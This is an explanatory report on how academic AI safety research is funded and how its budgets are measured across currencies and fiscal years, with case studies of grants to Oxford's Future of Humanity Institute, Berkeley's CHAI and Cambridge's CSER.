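# How much academic AI safety research is funded and spent, and how its budgets are compared across currencies

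## What counts as academic AI safety research, and what a budget figure measures

AI safety researchers try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, above all from the most capable systems. They study how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intended, how to find out why a trained model behaves as it does, and how governments should oversee the companies that build such models. The field overlaps with research on existential risk, the risk of events that would kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. Existential-risk researchers study engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

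Four kinds of organisation do AI safety research. University institutes have their own director and research programme. The best known are the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Ordinary university research groups are smaller, usually a professor with a few doctoral students in a computer science or philosophy department. Non-profits outside universities, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research in California, rely mostly on donations. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ safety teams and pay for them from revenue and investors' money.

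In this report, academic AI safety research means research at universities on preventing harm from advanced AI, regardless of who funds it. This includes the work of a Berkeley doctoral student funded by a private donor, but not that of a government-funded researcher at a non-profit.

It is easy to establish where research was done, but harder to decide whether it counts as AI safety. A method for making image recognition more reliable might serve road safety, medicine or the control of far more powerful AI systems in the future. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets the rules for counting research spending, illustrates the same problem with a fuel-cell project funded by a defence ministry, which has energy as its content but defence as its purpose. For budget data, the OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015) recommends classifying projects by the funder's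 main purpose. That rule is workable for AI safety too, but it leaves out useful work funded for other reasons. Much of the difference between broad and narrow totals for the field comes from whether research is classified by purpose or by content.

### Three different questions

Someone who asks how much money academic AI safety gets may want to know how much researchers spend at universities, how much universities and public funders contribute from their own money, or what share of a particular institute's budget goes to AI when the institute works on several risks. These questions have different answers, and people often answer one when the person asking meant another.

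Suppose a university research group spends $1 million in a year, with $700,000 coming from a private foundation, $200,000 from a government agency and $100,000 from the university. Spending at universities is then $1 million, while funding from universities and public funders is $300,000. Treating the $300,000 as the size of academic research leaves out 70% of it, and adding the two figures together counts $300,000 twice.

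National statistics also separate these two measures. Statisticians can ask the organizations that perform research what they spent and who paid, or they can identify research funding in government budgets. The OECD generally prefers asking the performers because they know what they spent, but their answers arrive late. Budget figures are available sooner and show more clearly what the government intended the money to achieve. For measuring what a government itself pays, the guidance is to exclude money from other sources. For example, if a state research institute has a gross budget of 10 million and outside clients pay for 3 million of it, only 7 million counts.

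The share of a mixed institute's budget that goes to AI has to be estimated differently. Suppose an institute spends £2 million a year and employs twelve researchers, five of whom work on AI. Dividing the budget by headcount gives AI about £830,000, or 42%. But if donors have earmarked £1.2 million for AI, dividing it by grants gives 60%. Both methods are defensible. For bodies that do research alongside other things, the OECD advises statisticians to set a coefficient, meaning the share of the budget to count as research, and to publish it so that others can correct it. An estimate of AI spending at a mixed institute should also include its coefficient so that others can check it.

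### One grant, four figures

An award is the sum a funder promises, often for several years and sometimes with conditions. A budget is what an institute plans to spend in a given year. Income is what it receives in that year, and expenditure is what it spends.

An invented grant shows how much these can differ. In October 2024 a donor promises an American university institute $5.5 million over five years. The donor pays $3.3 million at once and will pay the other $2.2 million in the third year if a review of the work goes well. The institute plans to spend the money evenly, but hiring takes longer than the director hoped, so spending starts low and catches up later.

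| University year (July to June) | Award, $m | Income, $m | Budget, $m | Expenditure, $m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 2025-26 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 2026-27 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2027-28 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 2028-29 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Total | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

All four columns reach the same total, but in the first year the largest figure is eleven times the smallest. A list of awards would show the whole sum in 2024-25 and nothing for the next four years, even though the number of people at work rose for almost the entire period. If the review went badly and the donor withheld the last $2.2 million, the donor's database might still list the award at $5.5 million. Expenditure is the best of the four measures of how much research is under way in a given year, though awards are a better guide to what donors intend.

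According to the Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026), a costing report from the regulator of English universities, British universities record new donations and endowments as income in full in the year they receive them, which may be well before they spend the money. A large gift can therefore make income look high in one year and low in the next few, even if the work doesn't change.

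Government funding produces more figures because the money passes through more stages. The OECD distinguishes seven: forecasts, ministries' preliminary figures, proposals to parliament, the sums parliament votes at the start of the year, the final sums after any changes, obligations (the money departments commit), and expenditures. A minister who announces a new research programme may be using a figure from any of the early stages. The OECD counts a multi-year project in the year or years in which the government budgets for it, regardless of when the researchers do the work. The official series would therefore look like the award column if parliament voted all $5.5 million of the invented grant at once, and like the budget column if it voted the money year by year.

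Even expenditure can be recorded in two ways. Cash accounts record a purchase when the institute pays for it, and accruals accounts record it when the institute uses the resource or takes on the cost. If a server arrives in June and the institute pays the bill in August, the two methods can place the expense in different university years.

### Accounting years

Donors' lists usually go by calendar year, while universities mostly use other fiscal years. UCLA's fiscal year 2025, for instance, ran from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025, and British universities generally close their books on 31 July. British public bodies run from April to March, as in the Office for Students' *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). The American federal government starts its year on 1 October, so fiscal 2027 begins in October 2026 (*Hot Issues in Federal Grants Management*, 2026, slides from SRAI, a society of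 research administrators).

A payment made on 15 September 2025 falls in 2025 in a donor's list, fiscal 2026 at UCLA, 2025-26 at a British university, and fiscal 2025 for the US federal government.

The usual shortcut for converting university years to calendar years is to add half of each of the two university years that overlap the calendar year. For the invented grant, calendar 2025 gets half of $0.5 million plus half of $0.9 million, which is $0.7 million. This assumes that spending is even throughout each university year. If the institute hired nobody until January 2025, nearly all of the first $0.5 million was spent in calendar 2025, and the true figure is closer to $0.95 million.

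A British institute pays its staff in pounds, but its donor may promise dollars, so exchange rates can change the value of a grant between promise and payment even if its terms stay the same. Because of inflation, a pound or a dollar paid for more research in 2015 than it does now, so an institute whose budget stays flat for ten years can afford less work at the end than at the start.

### Overhead in the United States

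Overhead is the part of a grant that the university takes for buildings, administration and other shared costs. American universities call it indirect costs, or facilities and administrative costs. The Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* (2026) contrasts it with direct costs, such as salaries and laboratory supplies, which a university can tie to one project.

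Each university negotiates a percentage rate for overhead, or indirect costs, with the federal government. There is no central public register of these rates, but press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put them between 30% and 70%. The university adds the percentage to the direct costs, so at a rate of 50%, each dollar of direct cost brings another 50 cents, and overhead is at most a third of the total. In practice the share is lower because the rate applies only to some direct costs. These include salaries, supplies and travel, but not equipment, tuition, scholarships or anything above the first $50,000 of a payment to a partner institution. A group that buys a $400,000 computer as equipment, for example, pays no overhead on it. Across all American universities in fiscal 2024, direct costs were $91.3 billion and indirect costs were $26.2 billion, or 22% of the combined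 total.

Berkeley is near the top of the range. Its indirect cost rate for on-campus research rose from 50.4% in 2001-02 to 60.5% by 2021-22, according to the University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025).

Private donors often pay far less overhead. The largest donor in most records of this field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' overhead to 10% of direct costs, so a $110 grant may include $10 of overhead. The limit was the same under the donor's old name. Coefficient Giving typically allows other organisations 15%.

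The source of an award affects how much research it buys. Under the 10% limit, the hypothetical $5.5 million grant contains $5 million for research and $0.5 million for overhead. If the same $5.5 million came from a federal agency and Berkeley's 60.5% rate applied to every direct cost, it would contain about $3.4 million for research and $2.1 million for overhead. The private grant pays for nearly 50% more research, but the university still has to cover shared services such as heating. If those services cost roughly 60.5% of direct spending, $5 million of research requires about $3 million for them, and the university must find the missing $2.5 million elsewhere.

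In 2025 four US federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation (NSF), announced a flat rate of 15% for indirect costs. Universities sued and won all four cases, and the last one ended in April 2026 when the government let the deadline for a further appeal pass, according to the American Council on Education's *Higher Education Associations Fight Federal Cuts to Indirect Cost Rates* (2026). NSF's *Policy Notice* withdrew the 15% rate because Congress had required the agency to apply the rates that universities had negotiated for 2024.

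### Full economic costing in Britain

British universities first work out the full economic cost of a project, including the researchers' time and a share of buildings and administration, then ask the funder for part of it. The public research councils pay 80%, and the university must agree to cover the rest, according to *Costs you can apply for* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that contains the councils. A project with a full cost of £1 million therefore appears in a list of awards as £800,000.

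The University of Reading's *Introduction to full economic costing* describes a British university's overhead as a fixed sum for each full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full working time for a year or the same amount of time shared by several people. Doubling a project's travel costs therefore leaves the overhead unchanged, whereas it would raise the overhead at an American university. Under UKRI's *Full economic costing fund headings*, only "directly incurred" costs are money that the university demonstrably spent on the project, while charges for shared staff, space and services are based on estimates.

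Actual recovery falls short of 80%. The Office for Students found that universities in England and Northern Ireland recovered 66.6% of the full cost of their research in 2024-25. They recovered 69.8% on work for the research councils and 55.8% on work for British charities. UKRI's *Research financial sustainability* (2025) partly explains the gap: applicants trim staff time to make bids look competitive, pay rises exceed the inflation allowance, and projects overrun without extra money. UKRI also warns that universities use one method to cost a project and another for these annual returns, so the 80% and the 69.8% are not strictly comparable. The full cost in the returns also includes a margin above expenditure for long-term investment, so some of the shortfall is surplus that universities did not achieve rather than money they spent.

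None of these percentages applies to an American foundation's grant to Oxford or Cambridge, because the returns group overseas charities with company contracts and overseas governments under "Industry". The recovery rate for the whole category is 76.5%.

### Costs outside the budget

The largest cost that an institute's budget can omit is often the salary of its senior researcher, which a university department may keep paying while the professor leads the project. According to a guide from Research Councils UK, UKRI's predecessor, the British research councils include this time in a project's full cost. Other funders have left it out. An apparently old page from the University of Dundee lists the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity, as not paying for investigators' time, buildings or indirect costs.

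Suppose the professor in charge of the invented grant costs the university $250,000 a year in pay and benefits and spends two-fifths of her time on the project. Over five years, that time costs $500,000, which the award doesn't cover. Adding this to the $5 million of direct costs and applying Berkeley's overhead rate to the sum brings the project's cost to about $8.8 million, of which the donor pays 62%. This cost estimate is probably high, because a negotiated rate is an average over a whole campus, including laboratories, and people who work at desks and on rented computers need less from a building than chemists do.

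Some research is not funded by any award. If a philosophy lecturer writes a paper on AI risk in her contracted research time, it will not appear in any donor's database. In England and Northern Ireland, research that universities paid for themselves cost £3.26 billion in 2024-25, almost a fifth of the full cost of all university research, according to the Office for Students. Nobody knows how much of it concerns AI safety. An institute's accounts may also leave out the scholarships of doctoral students who work there. Universities recover only 44.2% of the full cost of training and supervising research students.

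Donated computing is even harder to see. If a company gives a group 100,000 hours on processors that rent for $2 an hour, the gift is worth $200,000, or 40% of what the invented institute spent in its first year. The gift may never appear in the group's budget, and an outsider can estimate its value only if the company or the group publishes the number of hours.

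## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, funded in pounds by an American donor

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in April 2024. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and studied humanity's prospects, focusing at first on the ethics of human enhancement and later on AI and engineered pandemics. FHI paid its staff in pounds, but its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, is based in San Francisco and lists its grants in dollars.

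### The first ten years

James Martin, a futurist and philanthropist, paid for FHI's early years through the Oxford school that now carries his name. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) dates this support from 2005 to 2015. Anders Sandberg, who joined FHI in 2006, reports in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the school gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 through a first grant and its extensions, and £1.2 million in a second round between 2012 and 2014. The first sum averages less than £190,000 a year. In its early years FHI had only three paid researchers besides its director.

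Amlin, a reinsurance company, added £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for joint research on whether insurers that rely on the same catastrophe models might fail together. Private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016, and Sandberg also mentions £225,000 from a private donor alongside the second Martin grant. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists three unnamed philanthropists and the Bright Horizons Foundation among the donors in 2008 and 2009.

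Sandberg divides FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 into 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The sums behind these shares total £4.2 million if the £760,000 already includes the £225,000, and £4.4 million if it doesn't. Either total averages about £0.4 million a year over 2006 to 2016. But the shares add up to 100% without including other grants that Sandberg describes elsewhere. For example, the European Union funded FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, which FHI shared with another Oxford centre from 2006 to 2008. Sandberg gives no sum for this funding. FHI's income must therefore have been higher than £0.4 million a year, by an unknown amount.

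Little of this early money paid for AI safety. ENHANCE was about human enhancement, and Amlin's grant was about insurance. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. According to Sandberg, researchers in the early years sometimes worked on less relevant topics to bring in funding.

### Larger grants from 2015

FHI's funding rose sharply after 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestselling book on the dangers of advanced AI. The first large sum came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that ran a grant competition for AI safety in 2015. Its *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists $1.5 million for a strategic AI research centre under Bostrom. Sandberg gives $1.8 million for FHI's researchers as a whole. At least part of the difference is a separate grant to Owain Evans, an FHI researcher who worked on how to infer human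 values.

Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) reports the grant for the centre differently, as £1 million for FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk together. This agrees with the $1.5 million figure if Oxford converted it at a little over $1.50 to the pound and rounded the result. Crediting the whole $1.5 million to FHI would overstate its share, since some of the money was for Cambridge.

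The same grant could also lead to double counting. Elon Musk paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's programme with $10 million. Open Philanthropy contributed another $1,186,000, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*. (Good Ventures is the foundation that ran Open Philanthropy until 2017.) Anyone who adds Open Philanthropy's grants to those of the Future of Life Institute counts that $1,186,000 twice, first as a grant to the institute and then as part of the institute's own grants.

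In August 2015 the EU-funded European Research Council awarded Bostrom €2 million to study how to make decisions about speculative but potentially catastrophic threats (Oxford Martin School, *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats*, 2015). The project ran for years, and its *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, in the EU's CORDIS database of research projects, covers April 2020 to March 2021.

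The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, supported an FHI project on population ethics. In December 2015 it also gave £10 million for a new centre on the future of intelligence. The centre was based in Cambridge, and FHI took part alongside Cambridge, Imperial College London and Berkeley, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). Most of the £10 million therefore doesn't belong in FHI's accounts.

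Sandberg names no British research council among FHI's funders. The public money he does record came from European bodies.

### The 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy first supported FHI in September 2016, with $115,652 for biosecurity research. In March 2017 it gave £1,620,452 for general support and recorded the grant as $1,995,425, which implies a rate of about $1.23 per pound.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) puts FHI's annual revenue and expenses at about £1 million each. Most of the revenue came from academic grants, which were irregular and hard to predict. FHI planned to add £1 million of the new grant to its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the other £620,452 on junior staff.

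Runway is the money an institute has in cash and pledges, divided by its planned yearly spending. The grant would lengthen FHI's runway from about four months to sixteen, counting only the reserves. Open Philanthropy hoped the longer runway would let FHI make job offers without waiting for grant decisions and keep staff on during gaps between grants.

About 62% of the award was therefore meant to stay in the bank. Open Philanthropy's awards to FHI rose from about $0.1 million in 2016 to $2 million in 2017, but FHI planned only £620,452 (about $764,000) of new spending, and may have spread even that over several years.

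Open Philanthropy also doubted that more funding would produce proportionally more good research. It attributed much of FHI's most important work to Bostrom. His research was already funded, and he gave junior researchers little guidance.

### The 2018 award

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy made a much larger award for work on AI, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", FHI's name for the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* describes a series of awards totalling up to £13,428,434 over three years. Open Philanthropy had so far committed $12,250,810 and would release the rest only if FHI succeeded in hiring. Oxford University's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* reports a total of up to £13.3 million, with £6 million committed up front.

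These figures can all be correct because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Average over three years |
|---|---|---|
| £13,428,434 | The most FHI could receive if hiring succeeded | £4.5m a year |
| £13.3m | The same maximum, as Oxford announced it in October 2018 | £4.4m a year |
| £6m | The part Open Philanthropy committed at the start | £2.0m a year |
| $12,250,810 | Everything Open Philanthropy had committed by January 2021 | $4.1m a year |

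The last row is the hardest to compare with the others because Open Philanthropy converted each commitment into dollars at the time and didn't publish the rates. At the average rate for July 2018, about $1.32 to the pound, $12,250,810 is £9.3 million. At $1.22, the rate implied by a grant to FHI in May 2020, it is £10.0 million. At these rates, Open Philanthropy had committed 69% to 75% of the maximum, or £3.1 million to £3.3 million a year, and £3.4 million to £4.1 million was still conditional.

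The dollar and pound figures on the donor's page can't be the same sum in two currencies. Dividing $12,250,810 by £13,428,434 gives a rate of $0.91 to the pound, and the pound has never traded that low. The same calculation for the 2017 grant gives $1.23, a normal rate for the time.

Open Philanthropy revised the amount five times between November 2018 and January 2021. Good Ventures' page has an earlier version, last revised in September 2019, with a maximum of £13,328,434 and commitments of $12,066,809.93. Open Philanthropy's maximum is exactly £100,000 higher, a change in only one digit. Open Philanthropy may have raised the limit, or one of the pages may have a typo. Oxford's figure of £13.3 million fits the lower maximum. The difference is less than 1% of the award, so it hardly matters for estimates of FHI's funding.

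The maximum award alone averages more than four times the approximately £1 million a year that FHI had recently been spending, and the £6 million averages twice that amount. FHI did grow quickly, with around 40 staff at its peak just before the pandemic, but these averages don't show how much it actually spent.

Only part of the award was for AI safety. Open Philanthropy says the largest parts were for a training programme for researchers, biosecurity, and FHI's research group on the governance of AI, but it didn't publish the amount for each. If AI received half of the maximum, for example, that would be £2.2 million a year, and a third would be £1.5 million.

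### A sum in pounds with a dollar sign

A review of AI safety organisations, written for donors in late 2018, gave the award as "$13.4m" over three years. The reviewer seems to have copied the number from the donor's page but written dollars instead of pounds, since the maximum award in pounds rounds to 13.4 million.

At the July 2018 rate of about $1.32 to the pound, £13,428,434 was worth $17.7 million. The review therefore understated the maximum award by about $4.3 million, or 24%. It put FHI's funding at about $4.5 million a year instead of $5.9 million. A reader who converted the mistaken dollar figure back into pounds would get only £10.2 million.

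When someone replaces a pound sign with a dollar sign without converting the amount, the percentage error depends only on the exchange rate. The figure is 24% too low at $1.32 to the pound and 18% too low at $1.22.

This error is hard to notice because $13.4 million is only about 9% above the $12,250,810 in Open Philanthropy's database, and someone comparing the two might attribute the gap to a later revision. The figures are close by coincidence. The review gave the full maximum, which was in pounds, as if it were in dollars, while the database lists only the committed part, correctly stated in dollars.

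Because Open Philanthropy set the maximum in pounds, changes in the exchange rate affected its costs more than FHI's. The full award would have cost $17.7 million at $1.32 to the pound and $16.4 million at $1.22, but FHI could have paid the same salaries at either rate.

### Later grants

In February 2020 Open Philanthropy gave $939,263 for new doctoral positions. A committee set the figure by combining its members' judgments, and Open Philanthropy updated it in October 2020, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute* page for the grant. In May 2020 two more grants paid for places on FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which gave people early in their careers two years at the institute. The *Future of Humanity Institute* page for the programme gives the amount as £1,298,023 ($1,586,224 at the time), a rate of $1.22 per pound.

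In 2021 the donor added $3,121,861 over two years for early-career researchers, paid through the university. Itouted another $400,000, for administration and operations, through an outside charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* dates this second grant to November 2021. Since it didn't go directly to Oxford, someone who looked only at the university's research income could miss it.

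Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI:

| Award date | Purpose | Listed amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Biosecurity | $115,652 |
| March 2017 | General support | $1,995,425 |
| July 2018 | AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy | $12,250,810 |
| February 2020 | Doctoral positions | $939,263 |
| May 2020 | Research Scholars Programme | $1,586,224 |
| 2021 | Research scholars programmes | $3,121,861 |
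| November 2021 | Administration and operations | $400,000 |
| Date unclear | Survey of economists | $30,000 |
| Total | | $20,439,235 |

The 2018 award was 60% of the total. At the exchange rates of those years, the eight grants were worth roughly £15 million to £17 million, more than three times the amount Sandberg records from the Martin School, Amlin and private donors up to 2016. The page *Future of Humanity Institute* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, also puts Open Philanthropy's grants at over $20 million by July 2022. It lists nearly $250,000 more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on existential risk.

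Even a complete list of grants to FHI would omit some funding for its research. In 2017, for example, Gregory Lewis received £15,000 from a separate programme, Effective Altruism Grants, for research on biological risks with FHI. A donor's database may list such a grant under the researcher's name instead of the institute's.

### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Sandberg reports that much of the 2018 award remained unspent because the Faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and then stopped it. He also describes a small grant that took 308 emails to reach FHI's account in the Faculty, although the donor and the university had approved it.

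Sandberg, an insider, warns that his account is not impartial. He blames the Faculty's slow procedures for much of FHI's decline, but concedes that FHI neglected university politics and several times misjudged how the rest of the university would receive its messages. The donor's records are consistent with his account of the money. Between September 2019 and January 2021, Open Philanthropy's commitments under the 2018 award rose by only $184,000, or 1.5%, even though several million pounds remained available if FHI could hire. The freeze is a likely reason, but FHI may instead have already filled most of the posts it wanted, or Open Philanthropy may have moved some of its support to the separate grants of 2020.

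Sandberg doesn't say how much "a large part" was. He could mean the conditional money that Open Philanthropy never committed, which was at least a quarter of the maximum. In that case, the $12,250,810 in the database might be close to what FHI eventually spent. He could also mean money that Oxford had received and couldn't spend, which would make the database figure too high. Only the university's accounts for the award could settle this.

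The freeze on fundraising apparently had exceptions, since Open Philanthropy made the $3.1 million grant through Oxford in 2021. But more money couldn't replace the researchers who left. As early as 2018, according to the review that misreported the award, FHI lacked suitable people more than money. After 2020, it could not hire suitable people even when it found them.

An institute in this position can look financially healthier as it shrinks if a donor considers only its runway, the time its money will last at current spending. Suppose it has £4 million in the bank and spends £2 million a year, which gives it a runway of two years. If half the staff leave and the university forbids it to replace them, spending falls to about £1 million a year and the runway doubles to four years.

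FHI's AI governance group, by then its largest team, left Oxford in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it moved to escape the Faculty's restrictions. Its work stopped counting as academic AI safety research under this report's definition, although many of the same people kept working on the same subject. A fall in university spending after 2021 could therefore overstate the fall in research.

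The 2018 award was the largest donation in the Faculty's history, but FHI could spend it on research only as fast as the Faculty let it hire. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg thinks long-term funding with few restrictions helps an institute like FHI more than a large sum does.

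## The Berkeley and Cambridge centres and what they spent

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge shared their finances for an annual review of AI safety organisations written for donors, so outsiders can compare their planned and actual spending in most years up to 2021. FHI didn't share its finances for the review.

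### CHAI's launch

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in August 2016. Much of its research concerns how a machine can work out what people want by observing what they do. According to a notice from CHAI (2016), Open Philanthropy awarded Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center, an average of about $1.1 million a year.

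The award was less than Russell's plans required. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* gives his estimate that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Split evenly over five years, the award would have covered 56% to 74% of the first year's cost and about a sixth of the later annual budget.

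Russell also had money for his own research and his students:

- about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute
- about $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the American military
- about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust

He had already committed most of this money or soon would, so it could not pay for a new centre. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy set its award without waiting for the result, because the competition was strong and the decision was months away.

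Seven other professors joined Russell as co-investigators or collaborators, three at Berkeley and four at Cornell and Michigan. Their universities presumably kept paying most of their salaries. If so, CHAI's spending leaves out much of the cost of the research published under its name.

Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast with the grant, giving a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation in the field. CHAI spent $1.45 million in 2018 and reached $2 million in 2019, so it apparently missed the spending target by about a year.

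From 2018 to 2020 CHAI spent an average of $1.7 million a year, about $600,000 more than an even annual share of its launch award. Part of the difference may have been launch money left over from the first two years, and part came from other grants. One of these was Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, an award of $200,000 over two years for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

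CHAI still depended heavily on one donor, Open Philanthropy, which had given it more than $17.1 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given just under $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds, which pools smaller donations, had given more than $120,000. Open Philanthropy had provided 95% of the three donors' combined total.

### What CHAI planned and what it spent

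CHAI spent much less than planned in 2019, 2020 and 2021:

| Year | Budget | Expenditure | Below budget | Cash and pledges at year's end | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | $1.45m | – | – | – |
| 2019 | about $3m | $2.0m | 33% | $4.65m | 2.2 years |
| 2020 | $2.15m | $1.65m | 23% | $3.89m | 1.8 years |
| 2021 | $2.2m | $1.25m | 43% | about $11m | about 6 years |
| 2022 | $1.75m | – | – | – | – |

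Each review came out in December, before the calendar year ended, so its latest spending figure was partly an estimate unless CHAI was using university years, which end in June. Later reviews repeated the 2019 and 2020 figures unchanged, so any estimates in those figures were probably close.

The pandemic explains at least part of the underspending in 2020 and 2021, when travel and visits largely stopped, but not the underspending in 2019. The 2019 budget is the least certain in the table because the reviewer estimated it from CHAI's accounts, and it may have included posts that CHAI hoped to fill but had no firm plan to. Even leaving out 2019, CHAI spent only two-thirds of its budget for 2020 and 2021 ($2.9 million of $4.35 million).

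CHAI's budgets also give the wrong trend for its spending, which fell by 24% between 2020 and 2021 while its budget rose by 2%.

### The 2021 grant

In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a much larger award. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists $11,955,246 over five years for CHAI to expand its research and train more students.

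Open Philanthropy changed the 2021 award to this amount in April 2024. The original amount can be estimated from the $17.1 million total that the EA Forum gives for June 2022. Subtracting the 2016 and 2019 awards leaves a little over $11.3 million for 2021, so the change added roughly $0.5 million to $0.6 million. This assumes that the total covers only the three awards made directly to Berkeley.

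CHAI spent $1.25 million in the year of the award. A list of awards by date would put almost $12 million in 2021, more than nine times that. Spreading the award evenly over its five years, a common way to estimate a budget, gives $2.4 million a year, which is much closer but still nearly double what CHAI spent from all sources. This estimate would also have shown CHAI growing in a year when its spending fell by a quarter.

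CHAI's runway rose over the same year from about 1.8 years to about 6. Most of the rise came from the new money, but some came from a smaller budget:

- At the end of 2020, CHAI had $3.89 million and planned to spend $2.2 million a year, a runway of 1.8 years.
- With the $11 million it had a year later and the same $2.2 million budget, its runway would have been 5 years.
- CHAI cut its budget for 2022 to $1.75 million, which stretched the $11 million to 6.3 years.

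So about 1.3 of the 4.5 extra years came from planning to do less. A donor who used runway to judge how urgently CHAI needed money would have correctly concluded that the need was not urgent.

CHAI's reported reserves are lower than its award and spending imply. CHAI started 2021 with $3.9 million, Open Philanthropy promised about $11.4 million more, and CHAI spent $1.25 million. That should have left about $14 million, even with no other income, but CHAI reported about $11 million, and the published figures don't show why. University overhead at the donor's limit of 10% of direct costs would explain about $1 million of the gap if CHAI counted only money it could spend on research. The $3.9 million may also have included some of the renewal, or CHAI may have left out money tied to particular projects.

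Using up the award on time would have required much faster spending. If CHAI had kept to its $1.75 million budget in 2022 and paid for everything from the 2021 award, it would have used $3 million by the end of that year. That would have left almost $9 million for the last three years, or $3 million a year. CHAI's highest recorded annual expenditure was $2 million, in 2019.

### Support for CHAI outside the university

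Open Philanthropy also paid for work at CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate charity that supports university researchers. A charity can often hire people and buy equipment faster than a university. The table lists these grants beside the awards made directly to UC Berkeley.

| Award date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Berkeley | Launch of CHAI | $5,555,550 |
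| November 2019 | Berkeley | Doctoral and postdoctoral research | $200,000 |
| January 2021 | Berkeley | Renewal | $11,955,246 |
| Probably November 2019 | BERI | Machine learning researchers and support for CHAI | $705,000 |
| Probably February 2022 | BERI | Computing cluster and part-time administrator | $1,126,160 |
| After February 2022 | BERI | Interns at CHAI | $500,000 |

The awards to Berkeley total $17.7 million, and the three to BERI total another $2.3 million. The BERI figure is incomplete because Open Philanthropy had already supported BERI's work with CHAI in July 2017 and January 2019. It may also include money for work that wasn't CHAI's, since part of the $705,000 paid for researchers BERI employed.

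Open Philanthropy's grant to BERI for the computing cluster equalled 90% of everything CHAI spent in 2021. If BERI owned the machines and paid the administrator, neither cost would appear in the university's accounts. The same applies to the interns' stipends, software and computing, which came from a two-year Open Philanthropy grant to BERI. CHAI's own spending therefore probably understates the amount of research done there.

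Searching a donor's database for "Berkeley" causes the opposite problem, because it picks up grants to other groups on the campus. Open Philanthropy also lists $2,587,634 over three years for computing in the laboratory of AI safety researcher Jacob Steinhardt, $775,000 for Anca Dragan's InterACT Laboratory, and $100,000 for a summer 2025 training course on testing AI systems by attacking them. Dragan was one of CHAI's original co-investigators, so her laboratory's research may overlap with CHAI's. All three grants count towards Berkeley's total but not CHAI's budget.

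### CSER's spending

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, founded CSER in 2012. It hired no one until 2015. CSER's researchers study engineered diseases, nuclear war, climate change and other global risks as well as AI.

CSER's money came from several grants that ended at different times. An early one was its share of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 joint award to Oxford and Cambridge for AI research. In late 2017 CSER had a budget of about £750,000 a year and needed new funding to survive beyond 2019, when its grants were due to run out. By late 2019 it had grants that ran until mid-2024.

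| University year | Budget | Expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| 2017-18 | about £750,000 | £789,000 |
| 2018-19 | about $1m | £801,000 |
| 2019-20 | £1,100,000 | £854,000 |
| 2020-21 | £880,000, later raised to £1,200,000 | 1,300,000, probably pounds |
| 2021-22 | 1,300,000, probably pounds | – |

The reviewer roughly estimated the 2018-19 budget at $1 million, which was worth about £0.8 million at the exchange rate of the time, close to what CSER spent.

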